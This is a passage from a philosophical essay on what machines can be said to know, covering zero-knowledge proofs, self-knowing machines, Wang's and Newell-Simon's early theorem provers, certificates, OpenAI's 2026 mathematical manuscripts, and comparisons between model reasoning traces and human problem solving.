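The extractor can do something that an ordinary verifier can't. It runs the prover up to the point where it has sent t = 8, and saves its state. It sends challenge 4 and gets the reply 9. Then it restores the saved state and sends challenge 9, to which the prover replies 3 + 9 × 7 = 66, which leaves 0. The extractor now has two equations with the same r:

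9 = r + 4x and 0 = r + 9x.

Subtracting them gives x = (9 − 0)/(4 − 9). Modulo 11, −5 is equivalent to 6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2, because 6 × 2 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Since 9 × 2 = 18 leaves a remainder of 7, the extractor has recovered the secret, x = 7.

The extractor can therefore compute the secret from any prover that can answer two different challenges to the same commitment. A program that doesn't have the secret can prepare for one challenge out of eleven, and it passes if the verifier picks that one. Cryptographers call the chance of passing this way the *knowledge error*. Repeating the protocol for ten rounds reduces it from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 26 billion. In the small example anyone could find x by trying eleven exponents, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find x.

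Bellare and Goldreich (1992) made the definition exact in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*. Their extractor must always succeed, but it may take longer with a prover that convinces the verifier less often. To separate a prover's behaviour from its computation, they describe it only by the probability of each message it might send next, given the conversation so far. They also reject the claim that only machines with limited computing power can meaningfully be said to know things.

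The definition thus supports the answers-only view, provided that "answers" includes replies the prover *would* give if someone could return it to an earlier state. Suppose a program stores a table with the right reply to each of the eleven challenges for the commitment 8. By this definition it knows x, even though it never does any arithmetic and may not label the number 7 as the secret anywhere. This seems right for a secret key, because a thief who copied the table could subtract two replies and recover the key.

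The same verdict is less clearly right for a belief. The program has x the way someone has a password, and need not believe or understand anything about it. The definition also applies only where the extracted answer can be checked against something, as a key or the factors of a number can be. It is harder to apply to a claim such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria".

### Why a finished record proves so little

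The complete record of the exchange above is the commitment 8, the challenge 4 and the reply 9. Anyone who knows the public number 13 can check the record, but it doesn't prove that the prover knew the secret, because someone without the secret can produce a record that passes the same check by working backwards.

The forger chooses the challenge and the reply first, say c = 6 and s = 5, then solves the verifier's equation for the commitment, t = 2^5/13^6. On division by 23, 2^5 = 32 leaves 9 and 13^6 leaves 6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 4, since 6 × 4 = 24 leaves 1, and 9 × 4 = 36 leaves 13. So the forger writes down the commitment 13, the challenge 6 and the reply 5. The record passes the check because 13 × 6 = 78 leaves 9, the same as 2^5.

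Nobody could detect the forgery from the three numbers alone, because an honest exchange in which the prover picked r = 7 and the verifier sent the challenge 6 would have produced the same three. The forger chose them in a different order, but the record does not show the order. In a live exchange, the forger would have to send 13 before seeing the challenge, and if the verifier then sent anything but 6, the forger could answer correctly only by a lucky guess.

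Cryptographers want such records to be easy to forge. If anyone can make one without the secret, then reading a genuine one can't reveal the secret, at least when the verifier picks its challenges at random. The name "zero-knowledge" comes from this idea.

A language model's reasoning trace is also a finished record, so reading it can't show whether the model used the steps in it. To find out, researchers have to test the model further, for example by rerunning it or altering its trace. This loosely resembles sending a fresh challenge in Schnorr's protocol, but no theorem connects a model's replies with its reasoning the way one connects the protocol's replies with the secret.

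### Machines that know their own code

A knowledge base can answer questions about what it knows. Logicians have studied how much a program can know about itself by considering an idealised machine that knows arithmetic, draws every logical consequence of what it knows and, whenever it knows something, knows that it does. Everything the machine knows is true, a property called *factivity*. A program e lists everything the machine knows, one sentence after another. The list never ends, so no real computer could complete it.

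The logician William Reinhardt showed that such a machine can't know both that e is its own program and that everything it knows is true. The reason becomes clear if we suppose that it does know both. By a method of Kurt Gödel's, it can construct a sentence G that amounts to "program e never lists G". It could then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I know G. Then G is true, because everything I know is true. So program e never lists G. But e lists everything I know, so I don't know G, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore I don't know G.
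2. Program e lists only what I know, so it never lists G.
3. G is therefore true, and I have just proved it from things I know. So I do know G.

The last step contradicts the first. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) observes that arguments of this kind always rely on the machine *knowing* that it is factive, not just being factive. Without that knowledge, the machine can't move from "I know G" to "G is true", and the contradiction disappears.

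He then constructs a machine that does know its own code. For each number n, he writes a set of axioms that includes those of arithmetic and the statement "what I know is what program n lists". A computer can calculate from n the number of another program, which lists everything that follows from the axioms for n. For most values of n the two programs list different things, so the statement about program n is false, but a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that for some n they list the same things. A machine with the axioms for that n knows which program it is. Everything the machine knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

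Timothy Carlson had already shown that, conversely, a machine can know that everything it knows is true and that some program lists its knowledge, without knowing which one.

The restriction applies to full self-knowledge, so partial self-knowledge is still possible. Aldini, Graziani and Fano, in *A note on knowing machines*, describe a machine that knows both its code and its factivity for at least one specific case. Alexander reports that several machines can be ranked so that each knows the code of all of them and knows that those ranked below it are correct, although none knows that it is itself correct.

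These results matter for philosophers who require a knower to have some view of its own reliability, as BonJour did in the case of the clairvoyant. An idealised machine that knows its own program can't meet the strongest version of that requirement, knowing that it is right about everything. But Alexander's machine knows all the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, and it would be strange to deny that it knows arithmetic because it lacks this further knowledge. In Ernest Sosa's terms, it could have much animal knowledge and still have gaps in its reflective knowledge.

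J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can't be machines, because a mathematician can see that her own rules are consistent and a machine can't. Aaronson lists some well-known objections, including that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system of logic. If we allow a computer to make occasional mistakes too, the theorem no longer applies to it. The results on knowing machines don't help Lucas and Penrose either, because they leave open that a person is such a machine and doesn't know which one.

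### A question that an accurate system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's idea to AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may print "don't know" as often as it likes.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof of this, or good test results, or no good reason at all.
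- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human being has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In their main example, a system A has to say whether a given computer program always halts. The simplest version of the argument assumes that A always halts and doesn't use randomness. Let D be a program that runs A to check whether D always halts. D then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops immediately if A answers anything else.

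If A answered "yes", D would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore doesn't answer "yes", so D halts. That makes "no" wrong too, so A has to abstain. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that D halts. They have solved a problem that A can't, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

The result also holds for questions that can be settled in finite time. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably doesn't halt within T steps, but an accurate system that runs for slightly less than T steps must answer "don't know" when asked whether it does. A similar result holds for systems that are only approximately accurate. If every probability of halting that a system gives is within 0.25 of the true probability, there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time and about which the system must abstain.

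The proof is correct, but the definitions give "human-level reasoning" an unusual meaning. A system that fails on one problem doesn't have it, even if it does better than every mathematician on all the others. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such systems could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that if A is changed to handle D, the changed system will fail on a new program.

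The human proof also depends on the premise that A is accurate. The definition of trust requires people to assume this, but not to know it. Without the premise, they can prove only that D halts *if* A is accurate, and nothing in the argument prevents A from proving the same conditional. If they trust A by mistake, D may run forever, which would make their conclusion false.

The advantage they have over A comes from their position, not from any special human ability. Suppose someone asks a scrupulously truthful woman, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she answers "no", she has done what she said she wouldn't do, and if she answers "yes", she hasn't done what she said she would, so she has to keep silent. A bystander who trusts her can see that the correct answer is "no", and presumably she can see it too.

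A's abstention on D is similarly poor evidence of ignorance. A might contain a complete derivation showing that D halts if A is accurate, and still have to print "don't know", because printing "yes" would make the answer false. Another system that knew just as much about everything else might abstain because it had found no derivation. Both would give the same answer about D, and only examining what each had computed could tell them apart.

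## What a yes/no decision procedure can show of its reasoning

A program that only has to answer yes or no may still leave a record of how it reached its answer. In the late 1950s, two groups of researchers disagreed about what such a record had to contain to count as a proof.

### The Logic Theorist and Wang's program

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but don't guarantee success. *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND Corporation report from the same year, compares these heuristics with the methods people use to solve problems and contrasts them with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran.

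The team gave the program the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38. Most of the failed attempts ran out of time or memory, but the team knew that at least one of the other 14 theorems was impossible for the program to prove, however much time and memory it had.

All 52 belong to propositional logic, which covers how "not", "and", "or" and "if" combine whole statements. Logicians already had a decision procedure for it, the truth table, which goes through every combination of true and false. Newell, Shaw and Simon did not use truth tables because they "do not produce a proof in the meaning of Whitehead and Russell". Such a proof derives a new theorem from axioms or earlier theorems by fixed rules. The team also considered an automatic procedure that would produce these proofs, but estimated that it would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45.

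The logician Hao Wang thought the Logic Theorist had been compared with an especially inefficient algorithm. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for the IBM 704 computer that decides statements of propositional logic and prints a proof as it goes. He reports in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that it proved over 200 theorems from *Principia* in about 37 minutes. It spent under 3 of those minutes proving the theorems and the rest reading and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about 3 seconds, against 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. Theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove in 23 minutes, took about 6 seconds. The programs ran on different computers, so the times aren't directly comparable, but Wang's program also proved all 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist had been tested on.

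### Theorem 2.45, decided three ways

Theorem 2.45 states that if not (P or Q), then not P. For example, if it is neither raining nor snowing, then it isn't raining. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives the following truth table.

| P | Q | P or Q | not (P or Q) | not P | if not (P or Q), then not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | true |
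| true | false | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The last column contains only "true", so the statement is a theorem.

Wang's program works on lines with an arrow in the middle. A line is valid if at least one statement on the right is true whenever every statement on the left is true. The program starts with

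not (P or Q) → not P

and removes one connective at a time, always the leftmost:

1. → not P, P or Q. The program deletes the first "not" and moves what it negated to the other side of the arrow.
2. P → P or Q. It does the same with the other "not".
3. P → P, Q. An "or" on the right becomes a list.

No connectives remain, and P stands on both sides of the arrow, so the program prints "VALID" and "QED". The actual print-out starts with the line FDPQ-FP, where F means "not", D means "or" and the hyphen is the arrow. A student could follow the steps from the bottom up as an argument: if P is true, then "P or Q" is true, so if "P or Q" is false, P is false too.

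A proof in the style of *Principia* could start from an earlier theorem, "if P, then P or Q". Another earlier theorem lets us infer "if not B, then not A" from "if A, then B". Substituting P for A and "P or Q" for B gives theorem 2.45.

The verdict is the same each time, but the records differ. The truth table shows that the statement is always true, without connecting it to any other theorem, so Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that the table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. This obstacle was not deep, however, because the logician László Kalmár had shown in 1935 how to convert any truth table with only "true" in its last column into a proof from axioms.

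### Why Wang's rules leave a proof behind

Wang's procedure has two rules for each connective, one for each side of the arrow. Each rule removes a connective, so the process must end, and replaces a line with one or two simpler lines that are all valid exactly when the original line is. The program can therefore work backwards from the statement being tested, and if all the final lines are valid, the lines in reverse order are a proof.

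If a final line isn't valid, it gives a counterexample. Suppose we change the "or" in theorem 2.45 to "and", which gives "if not (P and Q), then not P". The first two steps go as before and lead to P → P and Q. An "and" on the right splits the line in two, P → P and P → Q. The first is valid, but the second isn't, because no letter appears on both sides. Making its left side true and its right side false gives P true and Q false. With those values, "not (P and Q)" is true and "not P" is false, so the altered statement is false.

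The Logic Theorist had a harder task because *Principia* relies on modus ponens, which derives q from p together with "if p, then q". Someone working backwards from q has to find a suitable p, and Wang points out that it could be of any length or complexity. For theorem 2.45, a suitable p is "if P, then P or Q". Heuristics help find such a p. Wang's rules, which derive from work by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, never need one, since every line consists of parts of the original statement. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson calls Wang's program the first truly powerful automatic theorem prover in *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics* (2023).

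Wang's print-out is both a certificate and a log of the program's main steps, while a finished proof from the Logic Theorist is only a certificate because it leaves out the false starts of a 12-minute search.

Wang could also set a switch that made his program omit the proofs and print only the answers, which cut the time for the 200 theorems from 37 minutes to 8. The program goes through the same steps in both settings, so someone who judges knowledge by process has no reason to treat them differently. But someone who asks for reasons and looks only at the output would credit the program with more knowledge when it prints the proofs.

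The record can also be far longer than the problem requires. A statement with k connectives may need 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. One of Wang's examples contains "if and only if" 13 times, and its proof has about 16,000 lines, although its truth table has only eight rows. The program decided it in under 30 minutes without printing, but Wang estimated that printing every line would take five hours, and he reports a run of only about 2,500 lines. The machine never needed to keep more than 13 lines waiting in memory, so it could go through a complete proof without storing the whole proof. If a knower must *have* a justification, it is unclear whether a proof that existed only a few lines at a time is enough. Requiring the whole proof to be stored is probably too strict, since people who add up a long column of figures also forget the early steps.

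### What each side was trying to achieve

Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) states that they devised the program to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, playing chess and understanding English prose. A truth table would have taught them little about this, because it works only where somebody has already found a systematic method.

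Wang originally planned to have a machine fill in every gap in the proofs in textbooks on subjects such as number theory, and he first needed a fast way to handle the underlying logic. He saw no reason why his program's proof of theorem 2.45 should be less acceptable, and he was right, since anyone can check it line by line. But a program can find an acceptable proof without searching for it as a person would, and he conceded that the two approaches were basically different.

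Wang learned something from one print-out that a bare "yes" would not have shown him. Whitehead and Russell had proved theorem 13.3, which is about identity, using the more advanced logic of "all" and "some". Wang's program marked each final line to show whether it had used the special rules for identity, and for this theorem it had used none of them. Wang at first suspected a programming error, but when he examined the theorem, he found that it follows from propositional logic alone.

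Wang also tried to make a machine choose theorems worth proving. The program formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems, but it had only crude tests for triviality, and he didn't try to analyse the results. A decision procedure can establish that a statement is a theorem without indicating whether a mathematician would care about it.

### Getting a solution from yes and no

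Some programs answer only yes or no and print no record of their reasoning. A questioner can still sometimes obtain a full solution from these answers by choosing the questions well.

Take three statements, x1, x2 and x3, and suppose that all of these conditions must hold:

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

A formula like this is *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole of it true. A program that only decides satisfiability will reveal such a choice in four answers:

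1. Is the formula satisfiable? Yes.
2. Is it satisfiable with x1 true? Yes, so keep x1 true.
3. Is it satisfiable with x1 and x2 both true? No, so make x2 false.
4. Is it satisfiable with x1 true, x2 false and x3 true? Yes, so keep x3 true.

The solution is true, false, true. Step 2 showed that a solution exists with x1 true, and the "no" in step 3 showed that x2 can't be true in that solution. So x2 must be false, and there is no need to ask whether it can be.

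The same method works for any number of letters. The questioner asks whether the formula is satisfiable, then sets each letter in turn to "true" and asks again, keeping "true" after a "yes" and changing it to "false" after a "no". This takes n + 1 questions for n letters, so a formula with 100 letters needs 101, although there are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to assign true and false to them. Each question may take a great deal of computation to answer, though.

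The questioner doesn't have to trust the program, because anyone can check the solution by putting it into the formula. If the program's first answer is a false "yes", this check will reveal it, but a false "no" ends the questioning with no solution to check.

The questioner here does much the same job as the cryptographers' knowledge extractor. If being able to supply a solution through its answers counts as having one, the satisfiability program has one. But it may not have represented any particular solution when it answered the first question. The questioner's procedure determines which solution comes out. The formula above also has the solution false, true, false, which a questioner who tried "false" first for each letter would have obtained instead.

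Someone could write up the exchange as "Suppose x1 is true. That can work. Suppose x2 is true as well. That can't, so x2 is false." This reads like a person working through cases, but the program supplied only three yeses and a no. A person would probably also explain that if x1 is true, the second condition makes x3 true, and the third condition then makes x2 false. The write-up lacks this explanation because the program didn't output one.

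Extraction also depends on which questions the program can answer. If it can decide whether 221 has a factor between 2 and any chosen limit, asking a few questions with different limits will reveal the factor 13. A program that only decides whether numbers are prime may always be right and still give no practical way to find the factors. Computers can already test whether a number is prime quickly, so any quick way to get factors from such answers would be a quick way to factor numbers, and nobody knows one.

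### When the answer is no

A solution is a short certificate for "yes". Certifying "no" requires showing that every combination fails. Suppose the formula above also required x2 and x3 to be both true or both false. If x1 is true, x3 must be true and x2 false. If x1 is false, x2 must be true and x3 false. Either way the new condition fails, so the formula has no solution. This certificate is short, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate that is short relative to the formula's length. Most complexity theorists suspect that some do not.

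A yes can have a much shorter certificate than a no, as the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The certificate for the first claim is a list of 7,824 colours, which fits into a kilobyte. Proving the second claim means ruling out all 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Their programs ran for about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes. Reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take roughly 250,000 years.

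Another program checked the proof, and mathematicians accept the result. On a reliabilist account, they know that no such colouring exists because they rely on a trustworthy checker. But nobody can survey the reasons, so it is much less clear that anybody knows *why* the limit lies at 7,825. The factor 13 both certifies and explains the answer for 221, while the certificate here explains almost nothing to a human reader.

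A statement with a long machine proof may also have a short proof. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, a standard way of refuting formulas step by step, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. A short counting argument shows the same thing. The length of a proof therefore depends on the language it is written in, and a more expressive language might allow a shorter proof about the triples.

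### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

Wang expected machines to help mathematicians sooner by formalising and checking proofs than by finding new ones. Recent language models have produced new proofs faster than they have been checked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems.

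Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For the rest, readers have only the written argument, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland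 told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A reliabilist would want them too. If the model produced confident but wrong proofs for many of those problems, and other checks removed those proofs, then the reliable process includes the checks as well as the model. If the model mostly stopped without claiming a proof, then more of the reliability comes from the model itself. We can't tell which happened from the published manuscripts alone.

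A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but only for the statement as written in Lean. Suppose a programmer defined a prime as any number above 1 that is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Lean would then accept a proof that 221, which is 13 × 17, is "prime". The proof would be valid under that definition, but the definition would be a wrong translation of the English term.

In September, OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a version in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't faithfully translate the written proof. Their main example is an estimate in one of its lemmas. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution,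 but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the proof in the Lean code, which few people can read, and a human referee still needs to check the written one.

That can be slow. Infobae reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem of his. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted holds that people still need to understand machine-made arguments and check them collectively.

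On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct. For now, outsiders can see the claimed result but none of the proof, as with a program that outputs only "yes".

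### Four origins of a readable trace

A trace that people can follow may have started as a log, a certificate, a translation or a story someone wrote afterwards. Readers often can't tell which from the wording alone, and one text can be more than one of these.

A log records steps as the program takes them. Wang's print-out is a log, and anyone who doubts this can read the program's roughly 1,000 lines and see that it prints each line of the print-out while working on it. A log is the best evidence for someone who judges knowledge by process. But an accurate log doesn't guarantee a true answer, because the program itself can be faulty. The Fermat program would correctly record every step that led it to wrongly classify 341 as prime.

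A certificate, such as a factor, a solution or a proof, proves that the program's answer is correct but doesn't show how the program reached it. It also shows that the program was able to output the certificate, which is close to what cryptographers mean by knowing a secret.

A translation restates another record in a different form, as Kalmár's method does with a truth table. An English account of a program's log would also be a translation. Such an account can be good evidence of the program's process, but the reader has to know that the original was a log and that the translation changed nothing important. The Navier–Stokes case shows that even a translation between two proofs can go wrong.

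An explanation written afterwards accounts for an answer the program already had, as a pupil's working would if it were stored in the lookup program's table. It shows at most that the system, or the person who wrote the text for it, could produce a suitable explanation, though that explanation may still be a good certificate. Mathematicians also write up their proofs afterwards and leave out the dead ends, and nobody concludes that they don't know their own theorems. But colleagues can question mathematicians to see whether they can defend a step or adapt the argument to a new problem.

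OpenAI's releases mix these origins. In August the company published solutions to ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean certificates. For each solution, OpenAI also supplied what its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls "a model's narration of its thinking process". A narration could be a translation of the reasoning trace or a story composed to fit the result. Even an accurate translation would show only what the model wrote while it worked. That text might not describe the computation that found the proof, and nobody can check this by reading 1,000 lines of code, as one can for Wang's program.

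## Machine traces compared with human reasoning

An accurate log shows what a program did. To learn whether people do anything similar, researchers also need a record of a person working on the same problem. They can't log a person's steps directly, so Newell and Simon used the nearest substitute and asked people to talk while they worked.

### Thinking aloud and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, proposed that a program can itself be a theory of how people solve problems. Such a theory predicts which problems someone will solve and roughly how long each will take. Their first evidence came from the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote to search for proofs. With the earlier theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in its memory, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It failed when they erased those theorems, but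 succeeded after fifteen minutes when they restored only theorem 2.03. People also do better with a hint or after solving easier problems first. But any program that reuses earlier results would benefit from having them, so this is weak evidence that the Logic Theorist used human methods.

A log allows a closer comparison. The team could make the program print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including the ones that failed, and compare this with what a person said aloud. Newell and colleagues treated thinking aloud as behaviour, like circling an answer in a test. They wrote that what it reveals about processes inside the speaker is a separate question.

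Newell and Simon (1961), in *GPS*, applied the method to the General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist. This program compares the expression it has with the one it needs, picks out a difference and looks for a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule doesn't fit the expression yet, making it fit becomes a new goal. In one problem, a person had to turn

(if R then not P) and (if not R then Q)

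into

not (not Q and P)

with the help of twelve rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Three of the rules matter here:

- Rule 6 turns "if A then B" into "not A or B".
- Rule 7 turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)".
- Rule 8 allows one to keep either half of "A and B" and drop the other.

The table paraphrases what the person said and what the program did.

| Person thinking aloud | General Problem Solver |
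|---|---|
| Considers dropping one half with rule 8, but sees that this would lose Q or P | Applies rule 8, finds that Q is missing from the result and gives up this line |
| Wants to get rid of both "ifs", so as to try rule 7 | Tries rule 7 and sets the goal of changing "if" to "or" |
| Applies rule 6 to both brackets together | Applies rule 6 to the left bracket, then to the right |
| Sees that rule 7 almost applies, but one R needs a "not" | Tries rule 7 again and sets the goal of changing the sign of that R |
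| Decides that rule 6 should have gone on the left bracket only, and goes back | Nothing corresponds |

By the fourth row, both have reached "(not R or not P) and (R or Q)". Rule 7 requires the two brackets to share a term, but "not R" and "R" don't match. So the person and the program have reached the same obstacle by nearly the same route. They differ most clearly in the last row, where the person reconsiders an earlier move that was legal. The program could abandon a line that failed, but its trace doesn't show it reconsidering one that was still open. The third row also differs a little, since the person handles both brackets at once.

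Newell and Simon concluded that the program was a good first approximation to a theory of how people solve problems of this kind. The program's trace matches the human transcript at many points, which is better evidence for that conclusion than a list of theorems proved. The strongest evidence is the shared false start with rule 8, because solvers with quite different methods may share the correct steps that a problem requires, but they have no such reason to share a dead end. However, Newell and Simon had used transcripts like this one to design the program, and it is easier to fit behaviour one has already studied than to predict new behaviour correctly.

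### Similar records from different processes

In 1958, Newell and colleagues considered the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They replied that a fully specified mechanism that produces the behaviour is strong evidence for the theory behind it, especially when no rival theory has such a mechanism. The only rival they knew of was exhaustive search, which they had dismissed as far too slow. That same summer, Hao Wang's decision procedure proved fast without being modelled on people, so they could no longer rely on the lack of a rival.

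This objection is weaker against the comparison of transcripts, because Wang's print-out doesn't resemble a student's false starts. But it still applies, because processes that differ only in details a record omits can leave the same record. "Sees that one R needs a 'not'" might describe a person who checked the symbols one by one or a person who noticed the mismatch at a glance. Newell and Simon could reply that their theory was only about the order of goals and methods. That limit is reasonable, but the match then supports only the claim that the two solvers pursued the same goals in a similar order.

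A researcher also has to decide which remark corresponds to which line of the trace, and one who expects a match may read it into "now I'm looking for a way to ...". Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate this work. Their program, PAS-I, took what a person said while solving a problem and produced a description of how that person's knowledge changed. Such a program interprets remarks consistently, but it still applies the assumptions its designers built into it.

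### A program that writes like a mathematician

Newell and Simon's trace resembled a person's steps but didn't read like human writing. In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) aimed to make both the steps and the writing human-like. Their program solves elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which generalise the idea of distance. Existing programs could already solve all of these problems, but theirs was new in writing up its solutions in prose that is hard to distinguish from a mathematician's.

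One of their examples is easier to follow with lockers. Suppose that no two people share a locker. If a certain locker belongs to somebody in the choir and also to somebody in the orchestra, then it belongs to somebody who is in both. The program's proof, translated into these terms, goes as follows:

1. Somebody in the choir, y, has the locker, and somebody in the orchestra, z, has it.
2. Since nobody shares a locker, y and z are the same person.
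3. We would like to find a person, u, who is in both groups and has the locker.
4. Therefore, setting u = y, we are done.

Each of the program's moves, such as unpacking a definition or applying a hypothesis, produces a piece of text, and the program joins the pieces with words like "since" and "therefore". The third step includes what the program was searching for, which a textbook proof might leave out.

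Ganesalingam and Gowers barred the program from any step that a good mathematician would not take, even a valid one. They argue that a program allowed to search freely soon has too many possibilities to explore, because each problem leads to further problems, while people somehow keep their searches small. They contrast their program with a system that Reiter built in the 1970s. In a version of the example with ordinary numbers, a set contains the difference of any two of its members, including a member minus itself, and the task is to show that if 5 is in the set, so is −5. A person might notice that 5 − 5 = 0, so 0 is in the set, and then that 0 − 5 = −5. Reiter's system looks for two members, x and y, with x − y = −5. The only member it has been given is 5, so it sets x = 5 and then y = 5, which leaves it trying to prove that 0 is −5, a mistake that a person would see before making it.

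Gowers tested the program's prose by publishing five problems on his blog, each with three solutions, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. He first invited comments on the solutions without mentioning a program, and later asked readers to vote on which one the program had written. Roughly half of the votes were right, compared with the third expected from guessing, so readers could tell the difference to some extent, but not reliably.

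This is a small Turing test for proofs, and it has the same limit, since the voters saw only the finished text. The problems were also routine, each with one natural route to the answer, so the students' steps and the program's would have been much alike in any case, and readers had to judge mainly by the phrasing.

### Resemblance in the steps and in the wording

Ganesalingam and Gowers claim that their program could not produce human-style output if it did not closely mirror how mathematicians think. That may be true of their program, because it builds its prose directly from the moves it makes in a proof. But the claim no longer holds in general, because language models now write fluent proofs without having been given a list of a good mathematician's moves.

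A machine trace can resemble human reasoning in only its steps or only its wording. No student would write anything like Wang's print-out, but a student could reason in the same steps. Conversely, anyone could turn a truth table into good English: "Suppose it is raining and snowing. Then the claim holds. Now suppose it is raining but not snowing ..." This reads like a person reasoning, and a person might reason this way with two letters. With thirty letters, the table would have over a billion cases, and no person would reason through them all.

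Human wording in a language model's trace is weak evidence that the model reasons as people do. Developers train these models to continue text that people wrote, so their traces would sound human whether or not the steps resembled human reasoning. To compare the steps, researchers need a feature of the trace that writing style doesn't determine.

### Whether models and people find the same problems hard

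One such feature is effort, which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, November 2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's trace. They didn't time the models because the time a model takes depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. A model runs its whole network once for each token, so a longer trace means more computation, whatever the words are.

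The problems were of seven types, including arithmetic, syllogisms and the ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Human times and model traces were both shortest for arithmetic and longest for ARC. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives a correlation of 0.97 between average trace length and average human time across the types, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a type, the mean correlation between individual problems was 0.57. The first figure is high but is based on only seven pairs of averages. The second means that human times account for about a third of the variation in trace length (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

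Most people see at once that 222 is not prime, because it is even, but need a while for 221. Among the prime-testing programs, only the division program shows a similar difference, with one division for 222 and six for 221. The Fermat program does about the same amount of work for both, and the lookup program reads one row each time. Comparing effort can therefore rule out some processes, but it can't show that the division program works as people do, because any method that tries small factors first would also fit.

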